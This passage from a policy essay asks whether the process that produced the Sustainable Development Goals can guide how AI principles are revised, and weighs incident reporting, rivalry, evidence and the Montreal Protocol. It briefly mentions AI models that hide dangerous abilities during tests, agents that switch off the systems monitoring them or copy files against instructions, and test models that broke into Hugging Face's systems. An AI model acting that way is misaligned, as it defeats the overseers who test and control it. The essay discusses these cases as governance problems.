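But governments can ignore an end date, as the SDG targets that expired in 2020 show, or use it to weaken a text. A government that disliked the OECD's clauses on human rights could refuse to renew the whole Recommendation until the others removed them. Keeping the old text in force until governments agree on a new one is safer than letting it expire, though it puts less pressure on them to agree. End dates probably suit detailed targets better than broad principles, since governments can drop an outdated target and keep the principle behind it.

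### Evidence before drafting

In the stocktaking phase, delegates spent a year reviewing evidence together before anyone drafted a goal. Von Haaren and Berger add that this phase helped to expose narrow political interests and gave delegates a shared idea of what development meant.

For AI, the evidence already exists. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a large group of experts with a secretariat at the UK AI Security Institute, came out a year after planning began in February 2025, so it took about as long as the working group's stocktaking. The UN AI panel was faster. The General Assembly appointed its members in February 2026, and they published in July.

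The process for updating AI principles lacks a period in which delegates study the evidence together before they negotiate. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), most countries, including many rich ones, lack the technical expertise to assess the most advanced models. Without a common briefing, their delegates would depend on what companies and better-equipped governments told them.

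The objection to a year of hearings on AI is that much of the evidence would be out of date before drafting began. A published report would be faster, but delegates could ignore it more easily than they could ignore each other during 29 days of meetings. Von Haaren and Berger worry that governments planning the next goals will use all the other conferences as an excuse to skip the stocktaking phase. Negotiators on AI could make the same excuse more convincingly, because they have two standing sources of evidence. A few weeks of joint briefings on the panel's latest findings, just before drafting, would probably keep most of the benefit of longer hearings.

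### Can the panel be both independent and accepted?

Joint briefings would help only if governments accepted the evidence, which the UN AI panel publishes without their approval. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said he was handing the July launch over to the co-chairs "in full respect for the Panel's independence" (United Nations, 2026).

Governments had disagreed about how independent the panel should be. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the bloc wanted a light link through which governments could give the panel administrative and governance guidance. The bloc also wanted a larger role in nominating the panel's members. He says richer countries fervently opposed any channel for government influence. Oweke was on one side of this argument, but Maria Ressa,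 one of the panel's co-chairs, also told the General Assembly in June that independence had been contentious, according to an automatic transcript (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary*, 2026).

The case for a link draws on two older bodies, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and its counterpart for biodiversity, IPBES. Their member governments help choose the questions, review drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers, while the scientists remain responsible for the findings. A government that has approved a summary can't easily dismiss it later. Oweke warns that if scientists work in complete isolation from governments, their findings may become irrelevant to policy.

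Requiring governments to approve assessments slows them down. An assessment takes IPBES about three years and the IPCC six or seven, and approval at the IPCC has become harder as climate change has become more political. The UN AI panel has to report every year. If its July report had needed government approval, it probably could not have come out within five months of the panel's appointment, and one government that disliked a section could have delayed the rest.

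Governments agreed much more readily that the panel should be independent of technology companies, but this may be harder to achieve. By Oweke's count, four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms. In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in the British newspaper Byline Times (*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*) that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Shared donors do not show that anyone changed a finding, and the panel's July report is hardly flattering to the industry, since it warns that concentrating AI in a few firms could undermine democratic accountability.

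The UN AI panel is more vulnerable to such criticism because its founding resolution left open how it would get its rules. In 2025 governments could not agree on detailed principles for the panel and settled for a vague text. Critics and defenders therefore have no standard, agreed by governments, for judging whether a member's employer or a donor's gift creates a conflict of interest. At the IPCC, by contrast, all member governments together decide the rules of procedure, including the conflict-of-interest policy.

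The panel can probably be both independent and accepted if governments help set its rules but have no influence over its findings. They could approve its conflict-of-interest policy and suggest questions for its yearly report, while the members alone decide what the report says. This is close to what the developing countries wanted. A government could still use its influence over rules or nominations to keep out scientists it disliked.

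So far, governments have accepted the panel more readily than the dispute suggests. Its members include Americans, Chinese, a Russian and an Iranian, and they broadly agree on the July report. At the June briefing, Uruguay's delegate called the panel impartial before reading a statement for the G77 and China. But the panel is less than a year old, and the need for consensus has made its findings cautious. Ressa told governments that 40 scientists who must agree move towards the centre, so governments would be getting "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling".

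The United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026), which summarizes a February meeting of diplomats and experts, suggests a remedy in which the panel would state openly where experts disagree and explain the assumptions behind each view. This would also help the people who revise AI principles, because disagreement among experts is a sign that wording on that subject may soon need to change.

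### Seats that cut across blocs

Shared seats weakened the blocs in the Open Working Group. No negotiation on AI uses a similar arrangement. The closest counterpart is the UN AI panel, whose members are spread across the regions but do not represent governments.

The old division between richer and poorer countries is poorly suited to AI. The panel reports that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent, leaving 10 per cent for all other countries. Germany, Kenya and Brazil may therefore want similar things from foreign developers, although they negotiate in different blocs. Sharing a seat would give them a reason to find out whether they do. Von Haaren and Berger think that today's looser alliances would allow even more varied groups than in 2013.

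The United States might refuse shared seats, however. Von Haaren and Berger, citing two interviews, write that it underestimated the working group's format and may not agree to a similar one again. Shared seats are also awkward for European Union members, which sometimes have to speak with one voice but may sit in different groups. This problem is probably larger for AI than it was for the SDGs, since EU countries now share an AI law. The OECD would gain little from shared seats, as most of its members are rich democracies. The format makes more sense for a text that all 193 UN members negotiate.

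### One text and the people who hold it

The co-chairs of the SDG talks kept control of a single draft, which prevented rival amendments from filling the text. Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the co-chairs of the Global Dialogue, have a similar position but no text to control. Camelli and de Mooij (2026) explain in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that the Dialogue is a non-negotiating forum by design.

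According to von Haaren and Berger, a single draft from the chairs keeps delegations from clinging to their first proposals and gives the impression that no side has won or lost. They contrast this with the 2024 talks on the Pact for the Future, which opened with a vague draft for governments to fill in. That approach may have made agreement harder. AI principles are much shorter than the SDGs, so a trusted pair of chairs could produce a complete draft more easily.

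This trust is in particular people, though, and may not survive a change of chairs. The UN now routinely pairs a chair from a richer country with one from a poorer country, but as the old blocs become less united, it is less clear which other governments they can reassure. Whoever controls the draft also decides what to leave out. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) reports that participants at a meeting in Geneva wanted more openness about how the organisers shape the Dialogue's agenda and inputs. Circulating every proposed amendment, as the SDG co-chairs did in 2014, would ease that worry with little extra work.

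### Measures that can change separately

The SDGs' indicators could improve every year without anyone reopening the goals. They were also sorted into three tiers by how ready they were, which let governments adopt indicators before anyone knew how to calculate them. The OECD's index of countries' progress on AI and the G7's questionnaire for AI companies are already separate from the political texts in a similar way, but neither appears to grade its measures by readiness.

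Grading indicators would be useful because little about AI is ready to be measured. The panel's July report describes methods for evaluating AI as underdeveloped and finds that the real-world effectiveness of dozens of existing governance instruments is rarely measured. At the February meeting, participants named the lack of shared definitions of harm, safety thresholds and evaluation methods as a major gap. Under a tier system, governments could still adopt an indicator such as the share of advanced models that outside testers have examined. They would mark it as lacking an agreed method and assign a named body to develop one, an approach that worked for the SDGs.

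When a promise relies on a separate measure, a change to the measure can also change what the promise means without a political decision, as happened with the World Bank's poverty line. Von Haaren and Berger say that some organisations used their control over existing databases to influence which indicators the SDGs got. AI companies would have much more of this power, since they hold the usage records, most of the test results and much of the knowledge about failures. Von Haaren and Berger recommend publishing guidelines in advance for choosing indicators, which would be easy to do for AI principles. They also want to keep political and corporate interests out of the selection, which would be much harder because many of the people who know how to test advanced models work for the companies that build them.

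### A forum where countries report

Each year, governments could report their progress on the SDGs at the High-level Political Forum and question each other about it. The Global Dialogue is the nearest counterpart for AI. Its first session drew 2,200 participants from over 100 countries, according to the co-chairs, but it was for discussion, not for reviewing countries' progress. Reporting under the G7's Hiroshima Process is closer to the Forum's reviews, but companies and other organisations report instead of countries.

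Regular reports would help governments notice when a principle had gone out of date. If twenty countries reported that they couldn't tell who was responsible for stopping an AI agent, the drafters would know which clause to revise first. Developing countries also trust the Forum strongly, partly because every member state and many outside groups can take part, as von Haaren and Berger point out. The Dialogue is similarly open and could earn the same trust.

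However, the Forum's reviews are voluntary, and it has had only a modest effect on what governments do. Some governments also use it for other disputes. At the 2025 meeting, for example, Russia claimed that sanctions against it were inhibiting sustainable development. Von Haaren and Berger think the Forum's eight days a year are too short for meaningful discussion, and the Dialogue meets for only two. The UN gave the Dialogue no new money from its regular budget, so it relies on voluntary contributions and existing staff. Diplomats at the February meeting also warned that the Dialogue could duplicate other forums and drift beyond its mandate.

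Governments would also need a text to report on. UNESCO's Recommendation is the best candidate at the UN, because most of the world's countries belong to UNESCO. Participants at the Geneva meeting suggested new commitments to work on before the next session, including red lines and a principle that AI must remain controllable.

### Does AI belong in the next development goals?

An AI goal among the successors to the SDGs would have an end date, indicators and a reporting forum. Esmat Zaidan, Jon Truby and their co-authors propose such a goal in *Hybrid global governance for responsible and inclusive Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It would be the eighteenth goal, covering responsible and inclusive AI for sustainable development, and would apply across all the others. It would combine four approaches to governing AI that now operate separately, based on principles, rights, risks and ethics.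 A United Nations University session description proposes a similar goal, "AI for Humanity", because the present goals do not capture AI's opportunities or its systemic risks.

The strongest point in favour of such a process is that nearly every country would take part. Camelli and de Mooij cite a count of 118 countries that existing international initiatives on AI governance leave out. Governments are interested in AI. In October, *AI at UNGA* (SDGCounting and Kickert, 2026) cited a UN count of 128 delegations that mentioned AI at that autumn's General Assembly, compared with five in 2022. But these governments disagreed. Donald Trump said his government would encourage faster development, while countries such as Brazil and Spain urged restraint.

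Zaidan and her co-authors call a new goal on AI politically feasible, and so does *Hybrid Global Governance for Responsible and Inclusive Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the Centre for International Law in Singapore, where Truby works. This is doubtful, since the United States has renounced the SDGs. An AI goal would bring in many countries with little influence over how companies build AI, but might lose the United States, which has the most. Von Haaren and Berger also list AI regulation among the new disputes that the next talks will have to deal with.

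The timing is also poor, because a new goal would probably not take effect before 2031 and might then have to last until about 2045.

It is also unclear whether AI is a single subject that suits a goal of its own. *The role of artificial intelligence in achieving the Sustainable Development Goals* (2019) reviewed the published evidence on each of the 169 targets and found that AI could support 128 and inhibit 58. These figures add up to 186, so at least 17 targets must be in both groups. The evidence predates ChatGPT, and the numbers would be different today. Still, the pattern favours writing AI into many targets over giving it its own goal. Within a single goal, it would be hard to weigh AI's benefits for efficiency against the tendency to widen inequality that the study also found.

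Other proposals connect AI to the goals without adding a new one. *Artificial Intelligence Literacy and Sustainable Development* (2026) calls AI literacy an "18th Goal" only as a metaphor for a skill that supports all seventeen. The Hamburg Declaration on responsible AI for the SDGs is a voluntary text that its organisers planned without negotiations between governments. Digital Watch's *Day 0 Event #189 Toward the Hamburg Declaration on Responsible AI* reports that speakers wanted it to be more concrete than the Global Digital Compact and to avoid duplicating other work. This method is quick, but governments feel less bound by a text they have not negotiated. Elsässer and Oo's argument that the world needs no new goals would also rule out an eighteenth.

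Results that a country can reach by a certain date, such as better access to computing power and more teachers with AI skills, belong in the next development goals. Standards of conduct, such as how a company should test a model or report a failure, need separate principles that governments can revise without waiting for the next development agenda.

### The case for leaving principles alone

Separate principles could change more often, but principles that change often may guide no one. Legislators in several places have copied the OECD's definitions, and each revision can leave their laws with the old wording. A company that works in ten countries would then have to follow whichever versions those countries had copied. Camelli and de Mooij cite a count of 2,220 AI governance initiatives worldwide by November 2025, and most officials cannot follow more than a few of them.

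Reopening a text puts earlier gains at risk, which is why the G77 resisted changes to the SDGs after July 2014. A principle also becomes more effective as people use it, because campaigners learn to quote it, auditors learn what evidence to ask for, and officials learn what others expect of them. When a new version replaces it, they have to relearn some of this.

The argument for stability is weaker when the old wording is out of date, and governments can sometimes replace one part without changing the rest. In 2023, for example, the OECD changed its definition of an AI system but not its principles. The case for stability is therefore stronger for broad aims than for definitions, thresholds and measures.

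Camelli and de Mooij propose a structure that could separate these parts, although their main purpose is to bring scattered initiatives together. It is a single framework with six annexes, including one on evaluating the most advanced models and another on access to computing infrastructure. In their view, cooperation on climate change, migration and health advanced only when governments did something similar. Governments would have to negotiate the framework, though, which they can't do in the Dialogue as it stands.

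### An illustration: reporting serious AI incidents

Suppose that in May 2024, when most people used AI through chatbots, the OECD's member governments had added a principle on reporting serious AI incidents, with three layers like those of the SDGs. Suppose also that over the next two years AI agents became common and the layers changed at different speeds.

| Layer | Wording in 2024 | Changes as agents become common |
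|---|---|---|
| Commitment, with no end date | Governments will ensure that organisations report serious AI incidents, and will share what they learn | None |
| Target, reviewed every two or three years | By 2026, every country has a body to which developers must report any incident in which AI contributes to a death, a serious injury or the failure of an essential service | In 2026, governments extend the duty to businesses that use agents, and to cases where an agent evades human control but harms nobody |
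| Indicators, revised every year | Number of countries with a reporting body (Tier I); share of incidents in the press that companies also reported officially (Tier II) | In 2025, statisticians add the share of reported incidents in which an AI agent acted without human approval (Tier III); it moves to Tier II in 2026 |

The indicators change first, and ministers don't have to approve the changes. In 2025 no country records whether an AI agent acted without approval, and experts disagree about what counts as approval. The statisticians still add an indicator for this and place it in Tier III, which gives the OECD a reason to develop a way to measure it. A year later the method exists, but only a few countries collect the data, so the indicator moves to Tier II.

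The second indicator in the 2024 list shows why the choice of measure matters. Suppose that in 2025 the press reports 50 serious incidents in a country, and companies have reported 20 of them to the national body. In 2026 the press reports 80, and companies have reported 48 of them. Official reports alone would exaggerate the rise in danger, because there are 2.4 times as many of them but only 1.6 times as many incidents in the press. The rest of the growth comes from companies reporting 60 per cent of incidents instead of 40 per cent, which is 1.5 times the earlier share (1.6 × 1.5 = 2.4). Journalists miss incidents too, so even this measure is rough.

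Statisticians cannot deal with every change, because an indicator can measure only what its target covers. Suppose an agent ignores an instruction and copies files it should not have touched, but is caught before it does any damage. Under the 2024 target, nobody has to report this, because nobody was hurt. Governments have to wait for the 2026 review to add such cases. In that review, they also extend the target to businesses that use agents, since a developer may never learn what its agent did on a customer's computers.

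The commitment stays the same because only the target defines an AI system, a serious incident and the organisations that must report.

The main weakness of the arrangement is the wait between reviews. At METR's latest rate, time horizons would grow about a hundredfold in two years and about a thousandfold in three, so a two-year interval looks much better than a three-year one. But governments have to write each new target into national rules, and companies have to adapt to those rules. With reviews every two years, some countries might still be carrying out one version when the next arrived.

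The commitment can last because it is vague, but that vagueness means a government could satisfy it with a reporting body that nobody uses. If governments let the target lapse, as they did with the SDG targets for 2020, the commitment alone would require very little of them.

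## Where does the comparison with AI break down?

The incident reporting example depends on governments being able to agree on a target, collect figures and adjust the target every few years. Six differences between development and AI make this harder for AI. Most of the difficulties also arose in the SDG talks in a milder form, but one or two had almost no counterpart there.

### Speed

Development changes slowly enough to plan for, and the officials who set the MDG on child mortality could first look back over a decade of data. Governments writing AI principles have no comparable record to plan from. The best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19 per cent in January 2025 to 88 per cent in 2026, according to the UN AI panel's July report. Suppose governments had agreed in early 2025 that outsiders must examine any model able to solve half of the FrontierMath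 problems. Within about a year, the best model would have been far above that threshold and the test would have been nearly too easy to tell the next models apart, so governments would have needed a new test as well as a new threshold.

Keeping AI principles current would also be hard with yearly revisions, like those of the SDG indicators. At METR's latest estimated growth rate, AI time horizons (the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take people) would grow about tenfold between revisions.

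But much of AI policy moves as slowly as development does. According to the panel, fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. Writing one, hiring people who can test models and training teachers all depend on ministries and budgets, which AI has not made ten times faster. Development can also change suddenly. Covid-19 reversed years of progress against poverty in one year, and mobile phones made the MDGs' indicator on telephone lines look dated within seven years.

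The difference in speed is therefore one of degree, though a very large one. It rules out fifteen-year targets for what AI models may do and three-year negotiations over technical thresholds, but broad aims can last much longer.

### Who has to act

A government that wants fewer children to die can vaccinate them and employ midwives, even if it needs help with the cost. Most governments have no comparable way to change how companies build the most capable AI models. In 2025, by the panel's figures, American institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. Private companies built 91 per cent of them. The United States also had 75 per cent of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, and China had 15 per cent. The supply of chips is even more concentrated: ASML in the Netherlands, TSMC in Taiwan and Nvidia in the United States each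 have at least 80 per cent of the world market for one essential step in it.

If Peru promised that developers would test advanced models before releasing them, it would be making a promise on behalf of companies in California and China.

The computing figures are a rough guide to who controls AI, because they show where the machines are, not who uses them. Chinese companies have rented computing power in other countries' data centres. The American government moved to restrict this in November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. At least until then, China could probably use more computing power than its 15 per cent share.

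Concentration also helps anyone writing rules. Ending tuberculosis takes action in nearly every country, whereas a rule on testing the most advanced AI models would cover most of those models if only the United States and China enforced it. Both governments have power over their companies. Natorski (2025) argues in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that states still make the decisive choices when international bodies set agendas on AI, negotiate texts and carry them out, however many companies take part. His chapter is about diplomacy, so it is better evidence of who writes the promises than of whether companies keep them. Tanner and colleagues note a more direct sign of state power, which is that the US government held up the release of Fable 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, in the summer of 2026.

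The development goals also depended on others besides the governments that had to meet them. A small number of rich countries provide most of the world's aid, and poorer countries could not make them pay. Companies had an interest in the SDGs too, and business was one of the UN's nine major groups. The final list left out a code of conduct for multinational companies, though that doesn't prove companies got it removed.

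Lobbying on AI is less predictable, because some companies ask for rules. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the UN Security Council for shared rules on AI. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, points out that a few well-funded companies could most easily comply with the kind of safety regime the two heads propose.

This difference is also a matter of degree, and it is smaller for the use of AI than for its development. Once a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone with enough computing power can run or alter the model, and the developer can do almost nothing about misuse. Every government then has to deal with how schools, banks, hospitals and criminals in its own country use it.

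### Missing a goal and breaching a limit

A country that set out to cut child deaths from 90 to 30 per 1,000 births, and reached 45, would have missed its MDG target. It would still have achieved three quarters of the planned cut, and many children would be alive because of it. Some AI principles can fail to prevent harm even when they are almost always followed. For example, a company might have a rule that its agents must never switch off the systems that monitor them. If the agents obey it in 99.99 per cent of tasks and carry out a million tasks a day, they break it 100 times a day, and one of those breaches may be enough to cause the harm the rule is meant to prevent.

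Good results elsewhere don't compensate for a breach either. If one laboratory loses control of a dangerous model, careful work by 192 governments cannot make up for it, whereas progress in India can offset a bad decade in another country when the UN calculates a world total.

Softening the wording, the tool negotiators used most in 2014 and 2015, also does not work for limits. A promise to increase the share of renewable energy "substantially" is weak but still useful, whereas a promise to refrain "substantially" from helping people make biological weapons would be absurd. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed to the Security Council that governments begin with a ban on using AI for that purpose, because every country could agree to it. He may be right that countries would accept this ban easily, but it would have to be absolute.

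Several things weaken this objection. Most AI principles concern matters of degree, such as fairness, transparency, skills and the effect on jobs, where partial progress has value. The SDGs also include a target that is close to a limit, which is to prevent the extinction of threatened species, since nobody can make up for an extinction later. Governments can also measure how well they are prepared to enforce a limit, for example by counting the countries that can test a model themselves.

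Limits need revising as well. In the summer of 2026, models that OpenAI was still testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts openly available AI models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told the Security Council that his team tried to defend itself with closed American models, but their safeguards blocked the work. The team used an open Chinese model instead. Delangue has a commercial interest in open models, but the case is a plausible example of a strict rule that hindered the people it should have protected.

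Limits that nobody may break even once differ in kind from the Millennium Development Goals, though. Reporting every few years is a reasonable way to track a country's school enrolment, but a report on a broken limit would come after the damage.

### Who holds the evidence

Statistical offices learn about child deaths from registers and household surveys and publish the results, and researchers elsewhere can check the calculation. For advanced AI models, the companies that build them hold most of the evidence. The panel reports that these companies largely design the methods for evaluating their own models, and that government experts mainly receive the test results developers choose to share. Some companies hold back models that exceed certain risk thresholds, but they set the thresholds themselves and nobody outside the companies verifies them.

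Companies also have stronger reasons for secrecy than most statistical offices. Some governments have hidden embarrassing poverty rates, but an honest test report could drive away a company's customers, lead to lawsuits and help its competitors.

The SDGs also started with very poor evidence. More than a third of the original indicators had no agreed method, and governments still write their own progress reports for the High-level Political Forum. The usual cause was a lack of money and staff, which takes decades to fix. But much of the evidence about AI already exists inside companies, so a law could make them hand it over. Some laws have started to do this. For example, providers of high-risk AI systems in the EU will have to report serious incidents, and California's SB 53 includes public reporting. In principle, governments could close the evidence gap on AI faster than they could build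 a statistical office in a poor country.

Disclosure would not solve one problem that the SDGs never had. AI models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and the panel warns that a model could hide dangerous abilities during a test, whether or not people instructed it to. A death rate does not change because someone measures it. If a company's own test results are wrong, publishing them only spreads the error. The difference between AI and the SDGs is therefore mostly one of degree, but the risk of models hiding their abilities is new.

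### Rivalry

A government does not become weaker when fewer children die in a rival country, but many officials see a rival's progress in AI as a threat. Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A government that believes this will be wary of any principle that might slow its own companies more than its rival's.

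This attitude has spread to the G20. The United States, China and Russia all accepted the group's AI principles in 2019. But when its digital ministers met in Cape Town in September 2025, the United States rejected the proposed joint declaration, according to Research ICT Africa's *A networked approach to capacity building*. South Africa, as chair, instead issued the *Digital Economy Working Group Chair's Statement* (2025), which did not commit the members. Research ICT Africa, a think tank that advised the South African presidency and supported the text, wrote in *RIA responds to G20 issue statements* (2025) that "key" members had not backed the agenda, so the United States may not have been alone. Two months later the United States boycotted the leaders' summit and did not sign its declaration, Africanews (2025) reported.

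#### Two groups of countries

Since then the United States and China have each gathered a group of countries. ITIF (2026), an American technology policy think tank, follows the growth of the American group, Pax Silica. Xinhua, China's state news agency, describes the Chinese group in *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

| | Pax Silica | World AI Cooperation Organization |
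|---|---|---|
| Led by | United States | China |
| Began | December 2025, with seven countries | July 2026, with 29 countries |
| Members include | Japan, South Korea, Britain, Australia, the EU (25 signatories by August 2026) | Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Laos |
| Stated purpose | Secure supplies of AI, chips and critical minerals | Cooperation on AI that is beneficial, safe and fair |
| Form | Non-binding declaration | Intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai |

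Neither group has written anything that replaces the OECD's principles. Experts at a July meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarised thought the Chinese organisation was more about appearances than clear commitments, and several asked what Pax Silica had to offer without a public plan. The danger to common principles comes from the pressure to choose between the two groups. Stanciuc (2026), in *Pax Silica*, describes a draft American letter to 35 countries that had signed a separate statement supporting AI. The letter says, "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." Reuters obtained the draft but could not establish when Washington would send it or whether the wording would change.

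Kazakhstan had caused the alarm by joining both groups, the only country known to have done so. Countries that belong to both could be very useful in a negotiation. Colombia got the SDGs started partly by not appearing to side with any bloc, and shared seats in the Open Working Group worked because governments were free to sit with unusual partners. An American policy of requiring countries to choose between the groups would make both approaches harder to repeat.

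#### What the rivals have agreed

Governments kept negotiating the SDGs after Russia annexed Crimea, and their rivalry did not prevent an agreement. The United States and China have also kept talking about AI, with gradually better results.

- In May 2026 they discussed safeguards in Beijing, and Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, reports that they signed nothing.
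- In September the United States proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping then agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.
- In November, after the two leaders met in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved.

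These agreements are narrow, and the other 191 UN members have no part in them. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the military understanding would work. Trump also warned at the Shenzhen talks that regulation could hold back innovation, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, lists chips and export controls among the disputes they left unsettled. The agreements do show that each side wants to avoid an accident or a misunderstanding with the other, which was not obvious a year earlier.

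Some researchers think the rivalry distracts attention from cooperation elsewhere. Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025), in *Pragmatic pluralism*, studied 327 documents from the G20, the African Union, ASEAN and APEC, and found that all four gave priority to the same ten themes. But governments can give priority to the same theme, such as gender equality or the digital economy, and want opposite things. The documents also end in 2024, a year before the G20's digital ministers failed to agree. The study is better evidence for regional cooperation on practical matters than for a common worldwide text.

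Rivalry makes AI principles different from development goals only in degree when the principles are broad, because signatories give up little, as they did with the SDGs. The difference is nearly one of kind for any rule that would slow a leading company or restrict an army.

### What could governments trade?

The SDG agreement was partly an exchange. Poorer countries accepted goals that many of them disliked, on subjects such as governance, and richer countries accepted dozens of targets on finance, trade and technology. Much of what the richer countries offered was promises, and aid has since fallen sharply, so poorer countries have good reason to ask for firmer commitments next time.

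The split between capacity-building and safety in AI resembles the older one between finance and monitoring, so a possible exchange is easy to describe. Poorer countries could get computing power, training and access to models, and in return accept common rules on testing, misuse and reporting incidents. Pakistan's foreign minister linked the two subjects when he told the Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology".

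The trouble is what the richer side would pay with. A government can raise aid money through taxes, and the recipient can seldom use it against the donor. Private companies own the best chips and models, and the countries that host them treat both as strategic assets. The panel's report also makes clear how awkward each form of payment would be:

| What a richer country could offer | Can it take the offer back? | Main difficulty |
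|---|---|---|
| Access to models or computing power over the internet | Yes | The recipient becomes dependent and could lose access in a dispute |
| Models with published weights | No | Nobody can stop the recipient, or anyone else, from removing the safeguards |
| Training, data in local languages, help with setting up testing bodies | Mostly not | Slow, and does little for a country that wants its own computing power |

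The first difficulty is already a practical concern. Tanner and colleagues report that many Pax Silica signatories wanted reassurance about access to the best American models after the government's hold on Fable 5. The last row looks like the most promising basis for a bargain because it poses the fewest security problems. The Global Fund on AI that the UN Secretary-General has proposed could help pay for what that row lists, if governments contributed.

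Chips are the obvious thing for the United States and China to bargain over, and looser American controls on them were one of Xi's main requests in September. But in November the United States tightened the rules, and Bessent said that Nvidia's second-best chip, the H200, was still the most advanced that China could buy with a licence. He added that Chinese companies were ordering few of them while China tried to build its own. He had an interest in playing down the effect of the controls, but if he is right, chips will become less useful for bargaining every year.

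Countries do trade over AI, but mostly within each group. Pax Silica offers its members shared investment opportunities and encourages them to coordinate export controls. Ten of its members, including India, signed a further declaration on supply chains in mid-November, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). China offers to help partners build their own AI, though the experts in July thought it had delivered more through openly released models than through diplomatic promises. The United States and China get loyalty in return, which does nothing to help the two groups agree on a shared text.

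Even so, the goals' weak obligations probably did more than payments to produce agreement in 2015. Non-binding AI principles could also pass with very little offered in exchange. Governments would need to offer each other something substantial only for stronger commitments, such as letting foreign experts inspect a model, so the two cases differ in degree.

### Which differences matter most?

The table ranks the six differences by how much of the comparison with the development goals each one removes.

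| Rank | Difference | Degree or kind | What it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kind of norm | Kind, but only for strict limits | Partial progress, softened wording and occasional voluntary reports as ways of handling a safety limit |
| 2 | Rivalry | Degree for broad aims, nearly kind for limits | The hope of one text with real obligations that the United States and China both accept |
| 3 | Evidence | Mostly degree | Reliable public indicators for the most capable models |
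| 4 | Who must act | Degree | The assumption that each government can carry out its own promises |
| 5 | Bargaining | Degree | Money as the main way of winning over reluctant countries |
| 6 | Speed | Degree | Long negotiations over details, and targets that last fifteen years |

The top two differences reinforce each other because rivals find strict limits the hardest to accept and to check. They affect few principles, but these include the ones meant to prevent the worst outcomes. Evidence ranks third, narrowly ahead of the fourth, because governments already have legal power over the companies on their territory, while nobody yet has a dependable test for a model that can tell it is being tested.

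The speed of AI development is the difference people mention most often, but it comes last here because governments can deal with much of it by separating broad aims from details and revising the details often. The SDG framework already did this with its indicators.

This ranking applies to a text meant for every country. For the OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, rivalry would drop to near the bottom, and the lack of independent evidence would probably matter more than anything except the strict limits.

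## Would other ways of revising international rules suit AI better?

Separating broad aims from details helps only if governments can change the details quickly. The treaties on the ozone layer and civil aviation let them do this without ratifying each change. The climate and biodiversity agreements rely on slower cycles. The EU's AI law includes a quick procedure for such changes.

### The ozone treaty's two speeds

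The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) limits how much of certain chemicals each country may produce and use. Governments can "adjust" the limit on a chemical the treaty already lists, and the new limit binds every party six months after the official notification. To add a new chemical, they have to amend the treaty, and an amendment binds only the countries that ratify it.

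The parties adjust the limits in response to evidence. They must review the limits at least every four years, and before each review they convene panels of experts, who report within a year. The parties first try to reach consensus on any change. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide, as long as it includes majorities of both the developing countries and the other countries voting.

Suppose 100 developing countries and 50 others vote. A proposal needs 100 votes, including at least 51 from developing countries and 26 from the others. If 90 developing countries and 20 others support it, it fails despite having 110 votes.

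Parties to the Montreal Protocol have adopted adjustments at seven meetings, from 1990 to 2018. The original text required richer countries to halve their use of the main CFCs, the chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the late 1990s. Adjustments in 1990 and 1992 replaced this with a complete phase-out from 1996. The procedure takes months. Changes that the parties agreed on 7 December 1995 took effect for all of them on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996).

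Amendments are much slower. The most recent covers HFCs, which replaced CFCs in cooling equipment. HFCs do not destroy ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) describes seven years of talks before governments agreed on the amendment in 2016. It took effect in 2019, and 175 of the 198 parties had ratified it by October 2026. HFC use was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year when the talks ended. At that rate, it would have roughly doubled or more during the seven years of talks.

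Adjustments are quick because governments consent to them in advance. *Landmark Agreement To Strengthen Montreal Protocol Provides Powerful Climate Mitigation*, a law journal article, notes that the US Congress included future adjustments when it wrote the Protocol into the Clean Air Act in 1990. The article also claims that a country can opt out of an adjustment, but the treaty makes adjustments "binding on all Parties".

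The Protocol has worked very well. The Ozone Secretariat reports that countries have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. The secretariat is assessing its own treaty, but atmospheric measurements support this assessment. NOAA (2026), the American agency for weather and oceans, found that the ozone layer's long-term recovery was still on track, although weather caused a greater loss that year.

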